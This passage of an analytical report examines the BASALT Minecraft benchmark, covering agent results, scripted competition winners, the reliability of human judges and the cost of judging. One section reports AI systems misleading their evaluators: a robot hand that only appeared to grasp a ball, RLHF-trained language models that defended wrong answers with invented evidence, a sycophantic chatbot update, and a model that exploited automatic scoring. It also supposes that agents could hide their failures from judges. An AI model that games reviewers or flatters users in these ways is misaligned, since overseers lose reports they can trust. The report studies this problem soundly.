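| OpenHA | 30.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% |

VPT's scores look worse than they should because it cannot take an instruction specifying the task. STEVE-1 is a fairer comparison, and the newer models still did far better than it in almost every category. OpenHA beat TextVLA in all three categories, most clearly in combat, but GroundingHA did better than OpenHA at moving around and interacting with objects.

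The larger models are also slow. TextVLA runs at 1.36 steps per second, while Minecraft normally runs at 20, so a cave search that lasts three minutes at normal speed would take TextVLA about 44 minutes.

The basic training method has changed less than the models. Wang and colleagues still train their agents to give a high probability to the recorded actions, as in behavioural cloning, and now to plans as well. One model can now follow many different instructions, which has largely replaced fine-tuning a separate copy of VPT for each task. But these results are success rates on tasks where it is clear whether the agent has finished, such as chopping down a tree or killing a sheep, so they do not show whether people would like a village house built by the same model.

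## What the 2021 and 2022 competitions found

In both BASALT competitions, the winning agent moved using a policy learned from people and built things using hand-written scripts. The best entry without scripted building came second each time. In 2022, the only year when the organisers ranked human players alongside the programs, every program finished far behind the humans.

### Entrants

| | 2021 | 2022 |
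|---|---|---|
| Teams | 37 | 63 |
| People | 358 | 446 |
| Submissions | 271 | 504 |
| Teams on the final leaderboard | 10 | 11 |
| Of these, teams above the cloning baseline | 7 | 8 |

The first three rows come from Milani and colleagues, though Shah and colleagues put registrations for 2021 at about 300. Milani and colleagues also report that 10 teams in 2021 and 11 in 2022 scored higher than the baselines, but those are the total numbers of teams on the leaderboards, and three teams scored below the baseline each year.

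Submissions nearly doubled in 2022, partly because of the new introductory track, but the number of teams that went beyond the organisers' example code hardly changed. In 2021, only about five teams used a method of their own. The MineRL diamond competition, by comparison, attracted about 450 people and 1,190 submissions. Shah and colleagues suspect that BASALT's lack of a reward function put people off, because teams could not easily tell whether a change had helped. Even FindCave, meant to be the easy task, was too hard for teams to test ideas quickly. The rankings therefore compare only a handful of serious attempts and are weak evidence of what the whole field could have done.

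### KAIROS and the 2021 result

A different team led on each task in 2021:

| Task | Best team | Score | Cloning baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | obsidian | 1.07 | −0.26 |
| MakeWaterfall | KAIROS | 2.81 | −0.43 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | NotYourRL | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| BuildVillageHouse | mina | 0.18 | −0.12 |

Nobody made much progress on the house-building task. Shah and colleagues report that the best agents on FindCave clearly beat the baseline but succeeded far less often than people do.

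The KAIROS team won overall because of its results on the waterfall task. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) describe the team's approach in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*. The organisers had supplied only 40 to 80 demonstrations per task that year, and some of these showed failures. The team tried behavioural cloning and a method that trains two networks against each other, but neither worked well enough with so little data and four days of computing. They therefore split each task into steps by hand and used learning for only some of the steps.

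One learned part was an image classifier. Team members labeled each of 81,888 frames from the demonstrations with any of 12 labels that applied, such as "inside cave", "facing wall" or "has animals", or with "none". More than half of the labels were "none", and only 1.3% were "inside cave". To help the classifier recognize rare situations, the team weighted each label by 1 minus its share of the total. This gave "inside cave" about twice the weight of "none", though "none" was about 40 times as common.

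The other learned part was a navigation policy, a network that imitated how the demonstrators moved. The team trained one for each task and kept only movement actions in the training data.

The agent also needed to remember where things were, but the rules did not allow it to read its position from the game. The team wrote code to estimate the position from the agent's actions. A walking player covers about 4.3 metres per second, or 0.216 metres per step, so the code moved the agent that far on a map each time it walked forward. It tracked the agent's direction by adding up its turns. When the classifier recognised an animal or a cave, the code marked it on the map. The code could not reliably detect when the agent was stuck. An agent that walked into a wall for ten seconds would end up 43 metres off on the map.

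A state machine connected these parts. This is a set of rules that decides which behaviour to run now and what should trigger the next one. On MakeWaterfall, it worked like this:

1. The navigation policy climbs the mountain.
2. When the classifier recognises a good location, a script empties the water bucket.
3. Another script walks the agent to a place from which to take the picture.
4. The agent throws a snowball to end the episode.

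For the pen and the house, a script repeated a sequence of building actions taken from the demonstrators. On all four tasks, another script took over and got the agent out of the water whenever the classifier detected that it was swimming.

The task required a beautiful waterfall and a scenic picture. For the picture, KAIROS used a small network as a classifier, with a label called "good waterfall view" that meant only that water was in view. This was enough to beat the other entries by a wide margin.

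### GoUp and the 2022 result

| Agent | Average | FindCave | Make­Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
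| Random agent | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

GoUp's lead over the baseline was about the same as the baseline's lead over an agent pressing random keys, and the weaker human scored 1.44 points above GoUp. The eight teams missing from the table averaged between −0.15 and −0.38, so most entries scored about the same as the example code.

Like KAIROS, GoUp used a state machine. The team noticed that all four tasks follow the same pattern, in which the agent walks around, finds a target and then does something there. For the walking, it fine-tuned VPT on the organisers' FindCave recordings. To find the targets, it trained several image networks on frames that its members had labelled by hand:

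| Target | Labelled images |
|---|---|
| Caves and holes | 10,000 |
| Flat ground | 10,000 |
| Animals | 4,000 |
| Mountain tops | 1,750 |

The team did not fully trust the network that looked for flat ground, so when it detected a building site, a script made the agent perform a few actions and checked how the image changed. If the ground was uneven, the agent tried to level it by digging or placing blocks, and if that failed, it tried somewhere else.

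The agent then built the house from fixed sequences of actions, with separate ones for pillars, walls and doors. It identified the current stage of building from the image. Small errors in the viewing angle could have put blocks in the wrong place, so the team aligned the agent's view using the Hough transform, a standard technique for finding straight lines in an image.

GoUp did best on the two tasks in which the agent builds something that stays put. A script can build a wall in much the same way every time, but animals wander off while the agent is building the pen, and a script can't ensure that there is a cave nearby. GoUp scored only 0.73 points below the weaker human player on MakeWaterfall, but more than two points below both human players on the animal pen.

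The human scores are a demanding standard. Both players helped write the BEDD paper, so they probably knew better than most people what the judges would look for, and an ordinary Minecraft player might have scored lower.

### What the detailed answers add

In the BEDD paper, Milani and colleagues break down the judges' answers for six competitors: GoUp, UniTeam, the baseline, the random agent and the two humans. GoUp's agent created waterfalls about as often as the human players, but it struggled on everything else the judges were asked about, including choice of location and picture quality. A benchmark that checked only for a waterfall would have made the task look almost solved.

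The answers for FindCave were more useful to a developer. The judges thought that GoUp's agent searched reasonably well and headed for places likely to have caves, but it still had trouble finding them. Milani and colleagues suggest that the cave detector limited the agent's performance. If so, the team should label more pictures of caves instead of working on the agent's movement.

This analysis uses 394 comparisons, so each of the six agents appears in only about 33 per task on average. That is enough to show a large gap in picture quality, but small differences between agents could easily be noise.

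### Hard to score, easy to script

The organisers chose these tasks to encourage research on learning from human feedback, but a task that is hard to score can still be fairly easy to script. For example, a programmer can tell an agent to climb a mountain, empty a bucket, walk away and turn around, even though nobody knows how to write a test for a beautiful waterfall. The result only has to look better than those of the other agents, many of which never made a waterfall.

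The organisers were looking for methods that would still work on tasks nobody had written scripts for, and GoUp's wall-building sequence would be useless on a fifth task. There is still a case for scoring only the behaviour, since someone who needs a working robot won't care whether part of it is scripted. Both winners also relied heavily on human knowledge, in the form of labelled images and recorded play.

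KAIROS also won the 2021 prize for human-likeness, even though it used scripts. The organisers based this prize on a separate set of comparisons in which judges chose the agent that behaved more like a person.

Milani and colleagues discuss this conflict between the competition's intent and its metric. Stricter rules would have meant more work checking entries and explaining which methods were allowed, so they relied on the research prizes instead. In 2022, the top three ranked teams received $7,000, $4,000 and $3,000. Each of the five advisers also chose one team for a $1,000 research prize after reading about its approach and watching a video of its agent. The advisers could look up the scores, but they generally preferred elegant and ambitious ideas even when the scores were low. Two chose UniTeam, two chose KABasalt, one chose KAIROS and none chose GoUp.

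The research prizes did reward work closer to the competition's purpose. KAIROS had dropped its winning approach from the year before and built an agent that learned from demonstrations and human preferences. Milani and colleagues describe this as a decision to follow the intent of the contest. KAIROS came ninth of the 11 listed teams. The ranking prizes were worth almost three times as much in total as the research prizes, so a team that only wanted to win would have been better off improving its scripts.

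However, the prizes for KAIROS and KABasalt are not evidence that their methods worked. The advisers were judging how promising an idea was, and both entries finished slightly below the cloning baseline. Milani and colleagues recommend that future contests offer a wider choice of example agents, so that teams can start from the kind of method the organisers want to see.

### Separating the method from the team

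KAIROS's two results don't establish that scripts beat learning from preferences, because in 2022 the team also faced new rivals, harder controls and a different version of the game, and it had VPT to start from. Comparing two teams in the same year is also difficult, because the rules limited the final training run but not the time teams spent beforehand labelling images, writing scripts or trying out ideas. GoUp's members labelled nearly 26,000 images. If UniTeam had put the same effort into its agent, the gap might have been smaller.

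A better way to test a method is to change one part of an agent and leave the rest alone. KAIROS did this with its 2021 system. Goecks and colleagues replaced the learned navigation policy with code that moved the agent at random, while keeping the classifier, map and scripts. Seven judges then compared videos of both versions, a purely cloned agent and the human demonstrators, giving 268 verdicts in total. These are the TrueSkill ratings for how well each did the task:

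| Task | Cloned agent | KAIROS with random movement | KAIROS with learned movement | Human demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 24.3 | 24.3 | 25.1 | 32.9 |
| MakeWaterfall | 15.2 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
| Animal pen | 21.9 | 23.6 | 26.5 | 33.9 |
| House | 19.8 | 25.8 | 23.8 | 39.1 |
| Average | 20.3 | 24.2 | 25.5 | 32.6 |

The learned policy raised the average score by 1.3 points. Given the uncertainty of the ratings, and assuming their errors are independent, there is about a 90% chance that this is a real improvement. The policy seems to have helped most with the waterfall and pen tasks. The house score fell, but the drop was small enough that it could be due to chance.

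Most of the advantage over cloning remained even when the agent wandered at random. This part of the comparison is less informative because the two agents differ in the classifier, the map and the scripts all at once. The judges also found KAIROS's agent more human-like than the cloned one, which had learned only from human demonstrations. Goecks and colleagues attributed this to the script for getting out of water, which the cloned agent lacked.

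On MakeWaterfall, judges rated KAIROS above the human demonstrators, but this does not show that it is better than people at the task. The demonstrators' videos were chosen at random and some did not show a success, and the gap in ratings is about as large as its uncertainty. In 2022, the two human players beat every program on the same task.

### Results since 2022

There is no known human-judged ranking of newer agents on these four tasks. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the most recent results in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*. They ran old and new agents in 11 worlds per task and counted how often the agents met a set of written criteria.

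Their own agent, Mirror, learns from videos of people playing, without a record of which keys they pressed. Its planner is a video model with 14 billion parameters, trained on Minecraft footage and then on the BASALT recordings for the task. It generates the next few frames a good player would see, given what has happened so far. A second network then predicts which actions would produce those frames.

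This second network starts out untrained, so its first guesses are mostly wrong. But each time the agent acts, it sees what that action really did, and the network trains on this. Some random noise in the actions lets the agent stumble on useful ones it has never tried, such as mining a block. The planner makes a new plan from wherever the agent ends up, so a mistake need not ruin the rest of the episode. Mirror needed five hours of play to get the results in the second row:

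| Agent | FindCave | Make­Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Mirror | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, trained on recorded actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam (2022) | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHA (2025) | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JARVIS-VLA (2025) | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp (2022) | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| KAIROS (2022) | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
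| VPT with behavioural cloning | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 11 worlds, each success adds nine percentage points to the success rate. Mirror succeeded at one more cave and one more waterfall when it used recorded actions, which could easily be luck. The scores of zero are also uncertain, since an agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 31% chance of failing in all 11 worlds.

Even so, Mirror did far better on FindCave than the 2025 vision-language-action models, OpenHA and JARVIS-VLA. Those two did no better than UniTeam's 2022 agent. Ryu and colleagues report that the two models struggled to follow the task descriptions. Mirror depended less on the descriptions because its planner had trained on recordings of each task.

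Ryu and colleagues believe Mirror is the first agent to complete MakeWaterfall through learned behaviour alone. Obsidian's 2021 agent, which learned to end the episode near its waterfall, may have done the same earlier, though with simpler controls.

The older agents allow a rough comparison between these success rates and the 2022 verdicts. On FindCave, the order is almost the same, with UniTeam ahead of GoUp, and KAIROS and the cloned agent behind. The results are very different for house building, BASALT's hardest task. GoUp's scripted agent from 2022 succeeded in 10 of 11 worlds, nearly matching people, but the 2022 judges had rated its houses more than a point below those of either human player.

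GoUp's 36% on MakeWaterfall also looks low for an agent that made waterfalls almost as often as people did. Ryu and colleagues saw it place the water and then freeze once it was underwater. This may explain the low score, because an agent that freezes at that point has made a waterfall but never takes the picture.

Mirror completed the waterfall task exactly as often as GoUp. Ryu and colleagues describe Mirror's waterfalls as varied and similar to those people make, but this is the developers' own opinion. The recordings of GoUp's agent are public, so judges could compare the two agents.

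## How reliable human verdicts are

A new comparison of Mirror and GoUp would be only as reliable as the judges' verdicts, which can go wrong in several ways. A judge may give a different verdict when shown the same two videos again. Two judges may disagree. Judges may easily tell a good agent from a hopeless one but fail to separate two similar agents. They may also agree consistently on a verdict that has little to do with what the task required. BASALT's published records contain a lot of evidence about whether judges can separate similar agents, some about whether verdicts follow the task, and very little about whether judges repeat their own verdicts or agree with each other.

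### Who the judges were

Shah and colleagues thank eight people for the comparisons that decided the 2021 ranking. In 2022 the organisers instead recruited 65 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. According to Milani and colleagues, workers needed at least 10,000 completed jobs and an acceptance rate of at least 99% from earlier clients, and had to pass a Minecraft quiz.

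The quiz asks, for example, which creatures can hurt a player, what a bed is for and which blocks drop an item when a player mines them by hand. Workers ticked every answer they thought applied, and passed if they got at least 65% of the boxes right, including wrong answers they correctly left blank. This pass mark is low because about two-thirds of the listed answers are correct, so someone who knew nothing about the game and ticked everything would have come close to passing. The quiz also covers only the rules of the game, and a person can know those without being good at spotting a badly placed house.

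The organisers then read the judges' written justifications, looking for duplicated or irrelevant text and for workers who gave the same answer to every task. They removed 417 of the 3,466 answers (12%), leaving 3,049. Milani and colleagues found the justifications very helpful for this and recommend that other contests collect them. This filtering removes answers from people who aren't trying, but not from a judge who watched carefully and still missed a gap in the fence. It would probably also catch fewer idle judges today, because a chatbot can easily write 100 plausible characters about a video that nobody watched. The public release includes the rejected workers' answers, so anyone can check whether removing them changed the ranking.

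About ten of the 65 judges gave more than 100 answers each, so they supplied at least a third of the verdicts. If a few of them shared an unusual taste, it could have affected the ratings, though less easily than in 2021, when there were very few judges.

It is also doubtful that the judges watched everything. They spent an average of 300 seconds on a FindCave match, including the time to fill in the form. A cave search lasts at most 180 seconds, so they could play both videos side by side with two minutes left for the form. On BuildVillageHouse they averaged 375 seconds, but an episode can last 720. Unless most agents ended their episodes early, many judges must have skipped through the house videos or sped them up, and they could have missed damage to the village.

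### Repetition and agreement

Organisers would have to show one person the same match twice, some time apart, to learn whether a judge repeats a verdict, and show two people the same match to learn whether judges agree. Neither the BEDD paper and its appendix nor the account of the 2022 contest reports any repeated matches or an agreement rate. The judging software chose matches to reduce uncertainty about the ranking, so it would not have repeated a match just to check the judges' consistency.

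Some pairs of videos were probably judged more than once anyway. The published data list the two videos behind each verdict. With 136 pairs of agents and ten worlds, each task has 1,360 possible matches. If the software had spread the 722 FindCave verdicts evenly over these, about 190 pairs of verdicts would concern the same two videos. That would be enough to estimate, to within several percentage points, how often judges agree. Any one judge would have too few repeats to check whether they give the same verdict twice. Even the busiest judge gave only about 300 answers across the four tasks, which on the same assumption would include only about eight such pairs.

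Anyone who does this calculation should also allow for agreement by luck. A common way to do so is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. Suppose each judge calls a draw in a share d of matches and otherwise picks left and right equally often. Chance agreement is then

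d² + (1 − d)² / 2

In 2022 judges called 37% of matches a draw, so two judges would agree 34% of the time by chance. If they had called 80% draws, chance agreement would be 66%, because two judges who usually say "draw" will agree most of the time even without watching the videos. An observed agreement of 70% would therefore give a kappa of 0.55 with 37% draws but only 0.12 with 80%.

### Draws

The 80% is not a made-up figure. Milani and colleagues give it as the draw rate for the 2021 competition, citing the official account of that contest, although the account itself does not state it. The rates for 2022 were much lower:

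| Task | Verdicts | Draws | Share of draws | Verdicts with a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 722 | 201 | 28% | 521 |
| MakeWaterfall | 682 | 210 | 31% | 472 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 914 | 404 | 44% | 510 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 731 | 320 | 44% | 411 |
| All four | 3,049 | 1,135 | 37% | 1,914 |

The organisers collected extra verdicts for the animal pen task, which raised its number of matches with a winner to about the same level as FindCave's. The house task still had the fewest such matches, although it has the most to judge.

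Milani and colleagues take the lower draw rate in 2022 as support for that year's set-up, but they also point out that the change from contractors to Mechanical Turk may explain the difference. The 2022 agents also started from VPT and behaved less alike. The 2022 pool included two human experts and an agent that acted at random, none of which appear in the 2021 ranking, and matches against them are usually easy to decide. Judges also had to justify their choices in writing, so calling a draw no longer saved them any effort. To separate these causes, someone would have to show the 2021 videos to judges using the 2022 form.

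A draw can also mean different things. Two agents may have built equally good pens, or both may have wandered around for five minutes and built nothing. The judge may have seen a difference but found it too small to matter, or may not have been paying attention. TrueSkill treats all of these as evidence that the two agents are about equally skilled, which is reasonable when both agents failed in the same way but not when the judge wasn't paying attention. The software tended to pair closely matched agents, so judges probably called more draws than they would have on randomly chosen pairs.

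### Telling similar agents apart

Suppose that, whenever judges pick a winner between agents A and B, each has the same chance of picking A. The closer this chance is to 50%, the more verdicts it takes to show that A is better:

| Chance that a judge picks A | Verdicts with a winner needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | About 30 |
| 60% | About 190 |
| 55% | About 780 |

These numbers give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. In 2022, each pair of agents had an average of only three or four such verdicts per task. TrueSkill partly makes up for this by using each agent's results against all its opponents, and the average agent took part in 80 to 108 matches per task. Those are plenty to place an agent somewhere between a human expert and random key presses, but much too few to rank the eight teams whose overall scores were within 0.23 points of each other.

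Shah and colleagues thought a rerun in 2021 might reorder the top three, but they described the gap between those three and everyone else as large. Even so, a rerun could change which teams finish in the top three. NotYourRL took third place, which came with a prize, and led mina by 0.50. If each task score has an independent error of about 0.7, a rerun would put mina ahead about one time in four.

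The public leaderboard from 2021 was far less stable. Shah and colleagues originally planned to require teams to spend an hour or two comparing other teams' agents before submitting each new set of their own after the first. The organisers also invited Minecraft players to take part and held a prize draw for people who contributed verdicts. They still got too few verdicts, and the final ranking was completely different from the leaderboard's.

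This was an imperfect test of whether human verdicts repeat, because the judges were different and teams could still improve their agents while the leaderboard was open. Competitors also had an interest in marking down their rivals. But the result shows that relying on the leaderboard would have been risky. The proposal allowed the organisers to send only the leaderboard's top entries to the paid judges if judging everyone proved too expensive, which might have cut a team that deserved a prize.

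More verdicts would not remove all the noise. In 2022 the organisers recorded the agents in about ten worlds per task, so the judges saw the same recordings repeatedly. An agent that makes a waterfall in exactly half of its attempts has a 17% chance of succeeding three times or fewer in ten recordings, and the same chance of succeeding seven times or more. A thousand judges could rate those ten videos very precisely, but the rating would still depend on how lucky the agent was in them. TrueSkill treats every match as a fresh performance, so its uncertainty estimate omits this sampling error and is probably too small.

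Shah and colleagues expected a second evaluation to give "similar and consistent results", and planned to use enough matches to overcome the variation between verdicts. Neither contest's account reports a second evaluation of the same agents, so the prediction remains untested. The 2022 ratings suggest it would hold for big differences between agents, since both human experts beat every program on all four tasks and the random agent came last on all four. The order of similarly rated teams would probably change. If the organisers also recorded new videos, luck in the recordings could change the result even if every judge was consistent.

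### Whether verdicts follow the task

Milani and colleagues recommend checking the verdicts by looking at the random agent's scores on each of the detailed questions, where it should do badly. If judges had rated it highly for building or navigation, something would be wrong with the judges or the data. The exception is the question about harm to the village, where a good score is correct because an agent that does nothing does no harm.

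This leaves the harm question without a proper check. A judge who never noticed damage would give the random agent the same good score as an attentive judge would. Organisers could add an agent that deliberately breaks a villager's house and see whether judges mark it down. They could also compare harm only among agents that built something, so that inactive agents do not get credit for avoiding harm.

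The check is also a weak test of finer judgements, because it can expose judges who click at random but not those who consistently reward the wrong thing. The judges' written justifications give some idea of what they paid attention to, and Milani and colleagues print one randomly chosen example per task. The FindCave judge praised one player for exploring a lot and visiting new places, and wrote that the other "went AFK" (left the keyboard). The judge did not mention a cave. That may be fair if neither player found one, but the judge was then ranking effort at exploration, which the task did not ask for. The house judge preferred a player who had built a house, while noting that it used the wrong type of block. That seems sensible when the other player had built none.

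Milani and colleagues take the four examples as a sign that judges generally knew Minecraft and understood the tasks. Four answers out of 3,049, all of which had already passed the filter, are weak evidence for this. The summary of the organisers' talk in NeurIPS's *Competition results and highlights* (2022) lists surprising decisions by the judges among the highlights, but gives no examples.

The tone of the justifications is not a good measure either. Milani and colleagues used software to classify them as positive, neutral or negative. It classified 92% as positive in matches with a human expert, 65% in matches with the cloning baseline and 63% in matches with the random agent. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, yet the judges' verdicts put the random agent about one point below the baseline. Each justification covers two players, so praise for one mixes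 with criticism of the other. Milani and colleagues also suspect that the judges were kinder because they knew the videos came from players in a competition.

A better test would use the detailed answers. If only one of two agents found a cave, the judge should normally have preferred that agent overall, and researchers could count how often this happened. They could also check whether judges tended to prefer the more human-like agent when both had found a cave. The instructions don't require human-like behaviour, but judges answer a question about it just before giving their overall verdict, which might lead them to count it. Milani and colleagues suggest using the dataset to learn which factors most influence overall verdicts, but their paper does not include that analysis.

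They also collected no information about the judges' backgrounds and wrote the tasks only in English. The verdicts therefore cannot show whether people from different places or with different experience of the game would find the same waterfall beautiful.

Shah and colleagues responded to the charge of bias by saying that competitors should be trying to please the judges anyway. This is a fair answer if competitors can find out what the judges like. The proposal relied on the public leaderboard for that, but the leaderboard turned out to be unreliable. In 2021, then, teams had only the task description and their own guesses to work out the judges' preferences.

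The reply also applies only to contests. Since 2023 BASALT has been a benchmark, and researchers who use it want to know whether an agent can do the task. According to the proposal, real-world uses would require organisers to check that judges' verdicts match what is actually valuable. The closest thing to such a check is Ryu and colleagues' count of successes, which agreed with the judges' verdicts on FindCave but not on the house task. The judges were not necessarily wrong about the houses, since a house can be ugly even if it meets every written criterion.

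### Judges who are misled

An agent can also look better on video than it is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how to train agents on people's comparisons of short clips. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reports that a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hold its fingers between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The judges rewarded this because they could not see depth in a flat image. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easier to see.

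Training strengthened whatever behaviour the judges preferred, and hovering in front of the ball was easier to learn than picking it up, so this behaviour could arise without the hand having any notion of deceiving people. The judges would still have been wrong even if they had agreed with each other perfectly and repeated every verdict.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models mislead human judges after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which here means training a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve of. Judges had three to ten minutes to check each of the model's answers to questions about long texts and each of its solutions to programming problems. After training, the model was better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges accepted wrong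 answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Some of its faulty programs passed the simple tests the judges wrote, and its code became harder to read. The researchers had not tried to make it misleading. Judges with more time might have done better, but BASALT's judges spent only about five minutes on a match.

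Users of a finished product can make similar mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its chatbot model GPT-4o because it flattered people too much. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), users in a small trial had seemed to like the update, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. This is one company's account of one failure, but it shows that ordinary users' approval can outweigh a correct warning from experts.

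BASALT agents can hide failures from judges in a way the robot hand could not, because they control the camera and judges see the world from the agent's point of view. An agent could build three good walls and never show the missing fourth, or end the episode before the judge can see that its cows have left the pen. Hiding damage is harder, since an agent has to look at a block to break it, but a judge who skips through the video may still miss it. The slow turn required at the end of the house task reduces the problem, as does the question on the waterfall form about who built the waterfall.

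The published accounts do not describe a BASALT agent that learned to fool the judges, and the proposal does not list this among the problems with human evaluation. There was little reason to expect it in 2021 and 2022, because an agent needs many rounds of feedback to discover what judges overlook. Most teams copied demonstrations or wrote scripts, and the final judges gave their verdicts only after training was over.

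That could change if developers train reward models on the dataset's 3,049 comparisons, as Milani and colleagues hope. An agent trained against such a model could try millions of behaviours. If the judges tended to miss broken fences, the reward model would probably learn to ignore them too, and the agent would have no reason to avoid breaking fences. Recent models already exploit weaknesses in automatic scoring, as METR found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. That does not show that they would exploit human judges' mistakes, but it is a reason to check before relying on the verdicts.

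Organisers could make agents' tricks less effective by giving judges more information. The rule against reading the game's internal data applies only to agents, so judges could have a second camera above the village, a tour of the finished building from all sides, or a count of the animals left in the pen a minute after the episode ends. The white lines in the robot experiment were a much simpler way to give judges more information, but the researchers could add them only because they had already noticed the trick.

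## What human judging costs

Showing judges the same match twice, or giving them a second camera, would take more of their time, which someone has to pay for. The BEDD paper records what BASALT's organisers paid in 2022.

### The 2022 bill

Milani and colleagues spent $14,849.16 on judging, or about $4.87 for each of the 3,049 valid comparisons. The judging took roughly 273 hours of the judges' time. They paid judges $3.75 per comparison, which comes to $11,434 for the valid ones. The other $3,415 includes bonuses for workers who helped fix problems with the form. It may also include Mechanical Turk's charges and payment for some of the 417 rejected answers, but the paper gives no breakdown.

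The organisers expected each comparison to take 15 minutes, which would have made the pay $15 an hour. Judges took 5.12 minutes on average, so they earned about $44 an hour. A datasheet in the same paper still lists the pay as roughly $15 an hour. At the intended rate, 273 hours would have cost about $4,100.

The average of 5.12 minutes is slightly lower than the 5.4 minutes per valid comparison calculated from the total hours. The lower figure may include the rejected answers. Those would then have taken about three minutes each, which is plausible for workers who weren't trying.

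The 15-minute estimate was sensible for a judge who watched both videos in full, one after the other. That would average 14.4 minutes over the 2022 mix of tasks, assuming two minutes for the form and that every episode ran to its time limit. Judges could save time by playing the videos side by side, and some episodes ended early. But because the fee was flat, judges could also earn more per hour by rushing. A judge who played two twelve-minute house videos side by side and spent two minutes on the form earned $16 an hour, while one who skipped through them and finished in five minutes earned $45. Organisers could reduce this incentive by paying more for tasks with longer videos.

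Draws raised the cost of a useful verdict. The average cost was $7.76 per comparison with a winner. It was about $6.75 for FindCave and $8.70 for the animal pen and house tasks, where judges called more draws.

The demonstrations had a separate budget of $10,000, enough for 500 hours at $20 an hour. The published dataset contains 361 hours. The contractors may have spent some of their time loading and restarting the game, or the organisers may not have spent the whole budget. The account of the 2022 competition gives a figure of 600 hours, which would have cost $12,000. The budget is therefore further evidence against that figure, although three members of the BASALT team recorded some of the play themselves.

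At $20 an hour, an average recording of a person building a village house cost about $2.17. A verdict on two agents' houses cost more than twice as much. Developers can reuse a recording to train any number of agents, but they need new verdicts for each new agent.

Judging was not the organisers' largest expense. According to Milani and colleagues, the 2022 prizes came to $20,000, including $1,000 for people who helped other participants. Shah and colleagues report that in 2021 the organisers gave 26 computing grants of $500 each, or $13,000 in total, to teams without enough resources of their own. These figures exclude the organisers' own work, such as building the judging site and checking nearly 3,500 written justifications.

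### The price of adding an agent

Each comparison involves two agents, so the average agent in 2022 appeared in about 359 of the 3,049 comparisons. Rating a new agent on the same number of comparisons would cost about $1,750 at the price the organisers paid, or about $460 at $15 an hour before any fees or bonuses.

Both figures are calculated from the 2022 totals, and no one has published an actual price for adding an agent. Both assume that judges work at the same speed and that the developer reuses the existing recordings of the other agents. The higher figure also assumes that the same share of spending goes on bonuses, fees and rejected answers.

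Adding an agent later costs twice as much as including it from the start. Human judging in 2022 cost about $873 for each of the 17 agents, and each comparison helped rate two agents that needed ratings. An agent added later is compared with agents that already have ratings, so each comparison provides needed information about only the new one.

In the 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues forecast a cost of about $100 per submission. The 2022 figure of $873 is almost nine times as much, but it covers four tasks, and the proposal does not make clear whether a "submission" is an agent for one task or a set of four. The 2022 cost was about $218 per agent for a single task. Most of the remaining overrun comes from the fee, since the cost at $15 an hour would have been about $60 per agent and task.

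The $1,750 cost of a single evaluation would hardly matter to a project the size of VPT, but it is three and a half times the computing grant that BASALT gave to teams short of resources.

A developer could buy fewer verdicts, but the ratings would be less certain. The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of verdicts, so half as many verdicts would make it about 40% larger. Halving the error would take four times as many verdicts and cost about $7,000.

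These are 2022 prices, and no similar breakdown is known for a human evaluation of agents from 2025 or 2026. For some newer agents, making the videos could take longer than judging them. TextVLA runs much more slowly than the game, so recording it once in each of BASALT's 44 test worlds would take about 67 hours on one machine if every episode ran to its time limit. Judges would need about 31 hours for 359 comparisons.

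### Waiting for results

The 2021 organisers planned to finish judging two weeks after the submission deadline of 15 October and to announce the winners on 12 November. They announced them about three weeks late, roughly a week before the competition workshop, which AIcrowd's schedule puts on 9 December. This happened even though there were fewer submissions than expected and none of the leading teams needed human feedback during retraining. Shah and colleagues mention technical problems with the new evaluation systems, and recommend leaving three months between the deadline and the workshop.

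Judging in 2022 also wasn't finished before the conference. The contest's discussion forum, AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* (2022), lists a thread from 3 November about choosing submissions for the final evaluation. The organisers' talk at NeurIPS presented only "preliminary" results, and Milani and colleagues collected verdicts until January 2023.

Seven people working full-time could do 273 hours of judging in a week, so the judging does not explain a delay of that length. The rest of the time probably went on recording the agents, fixing the form, checking answers and finding suitable workers. Better software would shorten much of this, and a team that reuses the BEDD code should be able to get results faster than the original organisers did.

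Delay is a bigger problem for developers, who need to know whether each change has helped. The 2021 organisers decided to pay judges only at the end because of the expense, and by then it was too late for teams to change their agents. Until then, teams had the public leaderboard, for which the proposal asked them to do one or two hours of comparisons with each new set of agents. At the speed of the 2022 judges, that is about 12 to 23 comparisons. An average set of agents would then appear in 24 to 46 comparisons, compared with 359 in 2022. Even if every team had done its share, the leaderboard would have been far less precise than the final ranking.

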